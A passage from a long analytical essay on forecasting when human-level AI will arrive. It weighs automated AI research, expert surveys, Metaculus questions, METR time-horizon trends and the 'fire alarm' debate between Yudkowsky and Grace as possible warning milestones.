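OpenAI's data also show that over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. A human-level researcher would have to do all of that. Naam cites these data as evidence that AI can automate only short stretches of research, which is fair, although success rates were rising over the same period.

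Anthropic tries to measure the same change across all its AI research. It rates each kind of work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached level 5.

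The rise is remarkable, but even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% took as long as before. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, so outsiders can't tell how strict the ratings were. METR had already criticised the company's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and loosely worded questions. It also pointed out that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

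Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is generous, because AI-written code costs almost nothing to produce, so there is less reason to keep it short than when people wrote it.

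Results from formal tests are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report, from the companies' own documents, that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If that comparison is fair, agents may soon need less help choosing what to try next.

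Agents also have difficulty improving work that people have already polished. The Decoder describes a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% had taken about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models a version near the record and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps people by picking the low-hanging apples. If people are still needed for the harder improvements, a large early gain could be followed by very little.

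### Is research getting faster?

If AIs that do AI research cause progress, progress should speed up as they improve, even before they can do the whole job. In September Naam could still argue that there was no sign of this. Anthropic had also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, despite the share of work that Claude was leading.

The evidence changed in November 2026, when METR reported on an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. The economist Noah Smith quotes its main findings in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration of late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic then acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

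METR's report relies on data that aren't public, and it measures progress on Anthropic's own index. The 80% is explicitly a guess. Even so, the report is much better evidence than a staff survey, because it concerns how quickly the models improved rather than how productive people felt. It also weakens one of Naam's main arguments, though not his claim that returns will diminish.

A doubling would be enough for the five-year claim only if no more than ten years of work remain. It also raises a question about Davidson's argument, because Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, far more than the number of top researchers in the whole field. If the pace has only doubled, then either the agents are still much worse than those researchers or something other than a lack of researchers is holding the work back, and quite possibly both. OpenAI's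 finding that its agents still need a lot of human steering suggests the first explanation, and its remark that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish suggests the second.

Some of the people closest to the work expect much more soon. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. Such an AI would go further than OpenAI's target for March 2028, which would leave people supervising the work. Mowshowitz writes that after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause.

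### Would the warning come too late?

A machine that could do everything an AI researcher does might already be HLMI. The Oxford definition mentions scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. A good researcher needs the first two every day, and needs a fair amount of social skill to win colleagues over or work out what users want. A system with all of these could probably learn most other office jobs. The milestone would then meet the five-year condition only trivially, because HLMI would already have arrived. Mowshowitz describes an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, which would also leave no gap between the milestone and HLMI.

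The objection is strongest if the milestone requires an AI to replace researchers completely. A company could widen the gap between the milestone and HLMI by splitting up the job. Thousands of systems that are excellent at algorithms, supervised by a few people with good judgement, might do nearly all the work of a research department without being able to run a school. Uther thought that even an infinitely powerful machine would need time to acquire the missing social skills, because it could learn them only by dealing with people, who respond at their own speed. If so, there would be a real interval between the AI researcher and HLMI, but the time needed to learn social skills is also a reason to doubt that the interval would be shorter than five years.

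METR's point about partial automation means that this milestone would give even less warning. Suppose that 20 years of work remain, and that AI makes research twice as fast for three years and then four times as fast for two. After those five years, 14 years' worth of the work is done. If a complete AI researcher then arrives and works ten times as fast as people do today, it finishes the remaining six years' worth in about seven months. The Oxford respondent's prediction would be correct, but people would have only those seven months to prepare. Someone who had chosen the first doubling of pace as the milestone would have had more than five and a half years, but would have been wrong by the wording of the 2011 question.

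## How long do forecasters expect the interval to be?

Forecasters are rarely asked how long after a milestone they expect HLMI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until 2024) lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, and nearly all of their designers asked for a date. To get an interval, a reader has to subtract the forecast date for the milestone from the forecast date for HLMI. The two forecasts should at least come from the same survey, because results can differ between surveys by much more than five years. Across twelve of the listed surveys, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranges from 2035 to 2074.

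### Solomonoff's ladder

Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, described a series of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) and estimated how long it might take to get from each one to the next.

| Milestone | Time after the previous step |
|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
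| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | As little as 5 to 10 years |
| A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields it was built for, such as mathematics and science | A few years |
| Machines with the combined ability of all computer scientists | Not much more than 10 years |
| Machines with many times that ability | About 11 years |

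HLMI in the 2011 sense probably belongs between the third and fourth rows, because the machine in the third row is good only at certain fields. If HLMI belongs near the third row, Solomonoff's trigger would have been reading and self-improvement together.

He calculated only the last interval. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with today's human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machines. Then:

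dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that money adds machines to the community, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at about 0.17, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because *c* is squared, the community grows faster and faster and becomes infinite at a definite date. This takes about 11 years if R is 0.1, meaning that each year's spending would buy a tenth of a human community at the starting price. With ten times as much money it takes less than 5 years, and with a tenth as much it takes about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

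The order of his milestones has proved less accurate than one of the intervals between them. He considered the general theory the most critical bottleneck, but language models can read almost any English text even though nobody has produced such a theory. If GPT-4 reached the reading milestone in March 2023, AI was solving research-level mathematics problems about three and a half years later, so "a few years" was a good estimate for that step, at least in mathematics.

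### Third grade, small talk and a Nobel Prize

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009, about when AI would reach several milestones. The paper describes most of them as active AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI doing third-grade schoolwork (age eight or nine) by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality science by 2045.

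The Turing test is forecast to be passed ten years after AI can do the schoolwork and five years before it can do Nobel-quality science. If Nobel-quality science stands in for HLMI, the Turing test only just meets the five-year limit.

But many respondents didn't expect the milestones in that order. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) found in *How long until human-level AI?* that the experts strongly disagreed about the order and agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. One thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality work, because a machine would need the same intelligence and would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. Another thought progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader, which is roughly what happened.

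For any respondent who expected the science milestone before the Turing test, the interval after the test was negative. So the five years don't represent a wait that any particular respondent expected. Five years is also short compared with the respondents' uncertainty. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives median dates for the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

Events partly support the expert who thought the Turing test was harder. In October 2024, two of the people behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Five months later, Jones and Bergen reported that an AI had passed the short Turing test. But AlphaFold did one part of the science very well and people did the rest, so it hardly met the milestone by itself.

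### What machine-learning researchers expect

AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which 352 machine-learning researchers answered in 2016. Here "HLMI" stands for *high-level* machine intelligence, which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than the 2011 one because it includes physical work and cost.

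The respondents gave 20 of 32 milestones at least a 50% chance each of being reached within ten years, including folding laundry as well as a shop assistant and winning the World Series of Poker. They gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years. As a group, they evidently didn't see those 20 milestones as triggers, since they expected HLMI to take at least another 35 years.

The respondents expected only one of the 32 milestones to fall within five years of HLMI. It was an AI that routinely thinks up and proves theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, which they expected in 43 years. The next latest milestone, expected in 34 years, was matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for mathematics students. One of the Oxford respondents in 2011 had also named an artificial mathematician.

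If OpenAI's recent manuscripts turn out to be good enough, AI will have reached the mathematical milestone more than 30 years earlier than forecast. HLMI would follow around 2028 if the short gap still holds, but if the old HLMI date of 2061 is right, the gap is about 35 years. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these possibilities, and only 31 people answered the mathematics question.

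### When will AI do AI research?

The answers about AI research are much harder to make sense of. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over particular jobs, including AI researcher, and then all jobs. Here are the answers, grouped by where respondents took their first degree, as the number of years after 2016 at which they put the chance at 50%.

| Region | HLMI (all tasks) | AI researcher | All jobs |
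|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 124 | 169 |
| Europe | Not given | 80 | 131 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would do every task better than people, including AI research, so it can't arrive before an automated AI researcher. Yet respondents from Asia put the automated researcher 79 years after HLMI, and those from North America put it 50 years after. Some other job labels in the paper's table conflict with its abstract, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

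Comparing one job with all jobs is more reasonable, because the same questionnaire asked about both. North Americans and Europeans put 45 to 51 years between the automation of AI researchers and the automation of all jobs. If their answers are taken literally, they strongly rejected the idea that automating AI research would soon trigger the rest. Asian respondents put the automation of all jobs five years before that of AI researchers, which is impossible. Fewer than 100 people answered the question about all jobs, so the regional groups were small and their medians unreliable.

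The next surveys suggest that wording explains much of the confusion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey added a task that amounts to doing AI research. Given one sentence describing a question, the AI must run the study and write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept. The chart of forecasts, apparently in order of date, places automated AI research before HLMI when it is described as this task and well after HLMI when it is described as the job of AI researcher.

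The same thing happens with the end point itself.

| Survey taken in | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of automating all jobs | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About a tenth of the people invited replied, and the results are based on 1,580 of them. The survey's organisers think staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. This matters because those staff have seen the newest systems.

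Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are so far apart. Before giving a date, the people asked about jobs had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them notice more obstacles. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Whatever the cause, a five-year interval can't mean much when forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same end point differ by 56 years.

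Even small changes to the form of the question affect the answers. In 2023, people who gave a year for each probability expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for each year expected it in 34. Grace and colleagues averaged over both groups. Individual forecasters can also change their answers over time. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* included some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

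One set of answers from 2023 suggests a short interval. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, five years before the respondents' forecast date for HLMI. So respondents may expect HLMI soon after the typical area of AI reaches human level. This inference is loose because most respondents also said progress had been accelerating, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before a machine can do everything.

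The surveys include a direct question about an interval, but that interval starts at HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Grace and colleagues also described the feedback argument, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That makes it harder to believe that the same respondents seriously expected decades between an automated AI researcher and HLMI.

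### Two kinds of AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and change them as often as they like. It has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI and a "general" AI will arrive. In each case, a single system has to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try hard to expose the machine |
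| Reasoning and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd-style questions | At least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| A harder academic skill | A better mathematics score than three-quarters of students on the SAT, a US university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% on programming problems of the kind set in job interviews |
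| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Controlling a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions |

In October 2022 the median forecasts were 2028 for the weaker system and 2040 for the stronger one, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament. That 12-year gap had fallen to about 5 years 3 months by August 2025 and was 5 years 7 months that November. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032, a gap of 4 years 2 months.

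Going by the difference between the two forecast dates, weakly general AI became a trigger between November and July. Nearly all of the change in the interval since 2022 came from the stronger system, which is now expected more than seven years earlier than it was then. The weaker system is still expected in 2028, as it was four years ago.

Its date may partly reflect awkward conditions. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, so someone may have to train a system specially to meet the conditions. If forecasters expect the robot's model-car condition to be met last, the four-year gap is mostly a forecast about robotics, which HLMI in the 2011 sense doesn't need. But a system could also meet all four of the stronger conditions and still be unable to negotiate a contract or manage a team.

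### Why subtracting medians can mislead

Even if both questions were perfect, the difference between two medians is not the median wait. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely:

| Case | Milestone | AGI | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2027 | 2045 | 18 |
| Second | 2030 | 2031 | 1 |
| Third | 2040 | 2041 | 1 |
| Median | 2030 | 2041 | 1 |

The forecaster's median wait is one year, but subtracting the median dates gives 11 years. AGI follows within five years in two of the three cases, so the milestone is a fairly good trigger for this person, although anyone who saw only the two medians would reject it.

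The gap between the median dates can also understate the wait. If the milestone comes in 2028, 2038 and 2038 in three cases, and AGI in 2039, 2053 and 2039 respectively, the medians are just a year apart. But the waits are 11, 15 and 1 years, so the median wait is 11 years and the milestone is a poor trigger.

Averages don't have this problem. In the first example, the average dates are about 6.7 years apart and the average wait is also about 6.7 years. But forecasters usually avoid averages for dates, because one answer of "the year 5000" can move the average by decades and an answer of "never" makes it meaningless. An average wait also doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive within five years of the milestone. To estimate that, a forecaster has to say which milestone dates go with which AGI dates, and Metaculus's two questions don't ask for this. By July, about 1,800 people had answered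 one question and 1,900 the other, and they weren't all the same people.

### Estimates of the interval itself

Shane Legg estimated the interval directly in 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

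Most of Legg's range falls inside the five-year window. The 2011 definition of HLMI lies between his two levels, because it explicitly includes scientific creativity but doesn't require the ability to compose a symphony. HLMI in that sense should therefore arrive sooner after minimal AGI than his range suggests, which makes minimal AGI a rather good milestone on his view. It would also be a late one, since a machine with the mental abilities of a typical person could already do a great many jobs.

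Legg's test for the first level is demanding. An AI has to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it have to search for months without finding a weakness. Those months would shorten the warning. When Kruel interviewed him, Legg gave 2028 as his 50% date for human-level AI. He now gives the same date for minimal AGI, which would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

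The Forecasting Research Institute, which published McCaslin and colleagues' work on informative questions, is well placed to collect such estimates from a larger group. But its conditional questions have mostly been about other outcomes, such as extinction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, but they don't show what forecasters would expect after a particular milestone.

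Experts might give very different answers even to a well-worded question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the institute's 2025 survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower. Discussion doesn't reliably reduce disagreement. In the 2022 tournament covered by *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% as they exchanged arguments, while the spread among specialists grew by 35%.

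### Counting doublings

Two Oxford respondents in 2011 preferred a measured trend to an event. The best-known candidate for such a trend today is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that each system completes with a 50% success rate.

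If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left is:

months left = months per doubling × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. Those would take 28 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and 49 months if it doubled every seven. Both are less than five years, so a 16-hour horizon would qualify as the milestone for anyone who accepts a year-long horizon as human-level AI.

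How quickly time horizons double is uncertain, but it may not determine the answer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. At the 89-day rate, seven doublings take about 20 months. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time was doubling in a little over four months. One researcher told Field and colleagues that he ignored the data from before 2024, because very short tasks are hard to time accurately, and planned on a doubling every four months.

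METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a system completes most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to half. This makes it hard to tell whether the trend is continuing, speeding up or slowing down. The estimate of the time left is affected much less, because an error of a factor of two is only one doubling. A true horizon of 8 or 32 hours, rather than 16, would put the year-long target four to seven months further away or closer. A correction in March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20%, which added up to about a third of a doubling to the distance left.

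The choice of target makes a larger difference. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a broader scale. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t* for each task, which could be anything from a minute to a year. Targets longer than a year are mostly unnecessary if people can divide bigger projects into parts, although someone who has spent a career in one field may know things that no single year of work would teach.

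Ngo's scale is much stricter than METR's, because it covers most cognitive tasks instead of mostly software and requires beating experts instead of succeeding half the time. Ngo thought the AI of early 2023 was at about one second. METR later gave GPT-4, released that March, a horizon of about three and a half minutes, which is about 210 times as long. If the same ratio holds now, a 16-hour horizon on METR's scale corresponds to less than five minutes on Ngo's.

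| Target | Doublings left | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work on METR's scale | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A year of work on METR's scale | 7 | 28 months | 49 months |
| A 40-year career on METR's scale | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |
| A one-year AGI on Ngo's scale, if the 2023 ratio holds | 14.7 | 59 months | 103 months |

The third row of the table comfortably meets the five-year condition at four months per doubling but misses it at seven. The last row, which is the closest to HLMI, only just meets the condition at four months, and it is based on Ngo's informal judgement of what AI could do in 2023.

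He also made a rough guess at the speed, a tenfold increase every year and a half, though he said he could be persuaded to double or halve it. That is a doubling every five and a half months, close to what METR later measured. Progress at that rate from one second in 2023 would reach a one-year AGI in about 2033.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejected a steady doubling rate. He guessed that AI would handle tasks of up to 2,000 seconds in 2026 and tasks of any length from 2027. He reasoned that an AI that had mastered half-hour tasks would need little extra training for much longer ones and would also speed up AI research. If he is right, counting doublings at a steady rate will overestimate the wait. An early sign would be a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

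Another reader of Ngo's proposal expected the scale to fail because tasks of equal length can differ too much in kind. He had once spent a month or two working out the principles of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and by the end he could immediately list the consequences of any change to the design. He expected language models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, which might also take a person a month, but thought that inventing something like the lidar would need new algorithms. Ngo replied that long tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but would become possible closer together than most people would expect.

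The smooth trend may hide such differences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, language models abruptly became much better at adding large numbers when told to work step by step. If the ability to build up new concepts over months is the last one missing, it could appear just as suddenly, or it could still be absent when the time horizon on software tasks passes a year.

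## Can there be a recognisable warning at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any event could serve as the kind of milestone the Oxford respondents had in mind. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he predicts that people will not agree that AGI is ten, five or two years away until a working AGI exists.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, and sees only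 calm faces.

He thinks a fire alarm ends this stand-off even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. (He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.) An alarm creates common knowledge because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. In his view, people who put off work on AI risk are waiting for a similar signal that won't come.

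One of his reasons is that breakthroughs have looked distant even to the people about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. Outsiders find the timing even harder to judge, because it depends on the people with the best ideas, and outsiders judge the difficulty by what they know themselves.

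The difficulty of today's work is also a poor guide, because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a student to be able to match, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks back then. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, however close AGI is, because they are paid to work on the hard parts.

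Yudkowsky's best-known evidence comes from a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, the panel tentatively offered two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the questions about trophies and suitcases, on which the best programs then scored 50% to 60%. Within months a program reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggle to say what will be impossible in two years can't know what will be impossible in ten.

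Both predictions seem to have held, though, since language models didn't pass 80% until 2019. The conclusion doesn't quite follow either. Suppose AGI requires ten separate advances, each with an even chance of arriving within ten years. Each has a 13% chance of arriving within two years, so a panellist couldn't rule out any one of them in that time with great confidence. But the chance that all ten arrive within ten years is about one in a thousand. This defence of the panel fails if the advances aren't separate, and in recent years a single technology has delivered several such advances at once.

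### Evidence and embarrassment

The essay combines two claims that can be true or false independently. The first, about evidence, is that no event before AGI will reliably show that AGI is near. The second, about social behaviour, is that no event will make it generally acceptable to act as if AGI were near.

Only the first matters for Sandberg and Bostrom's question. Someone who expects HLMI within five years of a rat-level machine doesn't need anyone else to agree, though a government might need wider agreement because it has to persuade legislators and voters before it can spend much money.

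Yudkowsky's best argument for the claim about evidence is that the first impressive tasks machines achieve are the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. A success is therefore evidence partly about AI and partly about the task. Deep Blue's victory, for example, was mostly evidence about chess. Yudkowsky accepts that an achievement can be a sign of real progress in AI, and he took AlphaGo as one because its methods were more general. But someone else could always reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. We can't measure how often a computer's victory at Go comes ten years before AGI, because we can observe only one history.

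The history of nuclear physics supports him less well than he suggests. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. When the news reached Leo Szilard, a physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, he quickly saw what it could mean. By August 1939 he had persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, four years after the discovery, so the discovery of fission would have passed the five-year test. Szilard treated it much like a trigger, but Fermi, who knew as much physics, thought a chain reaction unlikely.

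So a milestone can be decisive without being a fire alarm. But this is one case, and we remember Szilard because he was right. People who were equally sure about discoveries that led nowhere are harder to find.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking machine-learning researchers to name their personal fire alarms. Another reader pointed out that Kruel had already done much the same. A commenter thought researchers should also say how much warning their alarm would give.

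### Do people wait for an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), who led several of the AI Impacts surveys, replied in *Beyond fire alarms*. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but she doubts that people need one.

Grace argues that even in fires, alarms don't reliably overcome the fear of looking foolish. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats while a smoke alarm rang. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks that when alarms do empty a building, authority is often the reason. Students, for example, leave a dormitory because the university will be angry if they don't. Other alarms work by waking people who are asleep.

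On another reading of the original experiment, other people's calm changed what the students believed about the smoke. Those who ignored it said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was from a fire. They had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Perhaps they were hiding their embarrassment, even from themselves. But if their beliefs had changed, making it acceptable to leave wouldn't have been enough to get them out.

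Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing. Once a few people have left the building, others can follow without standing out.

She gives several examples of concern that grew this way. Researchers were already worried about the ozone layer when a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also didn't wait for an event that would convince everyone. Colleagues opposed them up to their conference at Asilomar in California.

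The examples show that groups can act on disputed evidence, but not that they usually act in time. Grace suspects that people will act together on AI too late. She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what to do in the meantime. He says the uncertainty will feel the same until nearly the end, so people should act now. She advises people to keep following the evidence and to allow for the possibility that those around them are making them too relaxed.

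Grace also points out that people built fire alarms. Someone chose a level of smoke, connected a detector to a siren and taught everyone to leave when it sounded. AI researchers could choose a measurable benchmark, persuade an authority to endorse it and agree in advance what people should do when a system reaches it. She half-jokingly proposes alarms that start blaring from every building when OpenAI's GPT-7 arrives and continue until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe.

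An alarm like this could solve the social problem even if the benchmark were poor evidence that AGI was near. But people would start to ignore it if it kept going off for nothing, so the authority would still need a milestone with few false alarms. Choosing one would require good evidence that AGI would soon follow it.

### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought he could name some useful signs. In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, he called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. Etzioni thought a pass on the full Turing test would come too late to be useful.

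By that standard, several of his warning signs have appeared, fully or in part. Language models had mastered the original Winograd questions before his article appeared. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though only in areas their operators have approved. AI agents run many machine-learning experiments, though people still choose most of the problems. But doctors are still responsible for nearly all their patients.

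Etzioni was sceptical about the dangers of AI and expected plenty of time between the first dead canary and human-level AI. His canaries were therefore a signal to start preparing and did not imply that human-level AI would follow within five years. The list also rested on one person's judgement about which abilities matter.

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone took up his idea and proposed a more systematic way to choose canaries, an earlier version of the method in their *Artificial Canaries*. They advised against asking machine-learning researchers for milestones on the way to HLMI, because those researchers aren't trained to identify them. Instead, they drew on interviews with experts about what deep learning will never be able to do and which limitations other people overlook. They turned the answers into a list of 34 missing abilities, from grammar and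 common sense to conscious perception.

They then drew their map, in which an arrow from one ability to another means only that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. An ability with unusually many outgoing arrows is a canary.

The example they explain most fully is flexible memory, which lets a system store what it has learned, find it again in a new situation and change it when new information arrives. Five arrows lead out of it, and one leads in from the ability to form compact representations, because no system can store every detail of what it sees.

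| Flexible memory should help a system to | Because the system has to |
|---|---|
| Reinterpret old data | Retrieve what it stored and alter it |
| Learn from data that keep changing | Correct earlier information as new information comes in |
| Keep learning over time | Add to its knowledge without starting again |
| Act where rewards come long after the actions that earned them | Remember what it did and update its best guess about what worked |
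| Reason by analogy | Compare a new situation with stored ones |

Some recent evidence fits the fourth row. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games in which a player may need many moves to find out what works. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on it with software that helped manage what the model kept in view. This software is much cruder than flexible memory and may have helped in other ways, but the higher score is the kind of improvement we would expect from the arrow.

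Their other canary from 2020, symbol-like representations, shows that a canary can be hard to observe. These are internal concepts that a system can separate, recombine and apply to different things, as a mathematician uses *x*. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar and mathematical reasoning depended on them. Language models are now excellent at both, yet researchers still argue about whether the models have such representations. Someone watching for this canary would have seen the abilities it was meant to predict and still not known whether the models had reached the milestone.

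Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the map. He argues that people need to know which pieces are missing to judge how far away AGI is, and that they probably won't know until the puzzle is complete. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that new research will require changes to their map. The map still has an advantage over private intuition because other people can see and dispute each arrow. But the arrows have no times attached, so even a correct map wouldn't show whether HLMI was five years away or twenty. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge the risk that a good map might bring HLMI closer by showing developers what to work on next.

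### A landscape instead of a path

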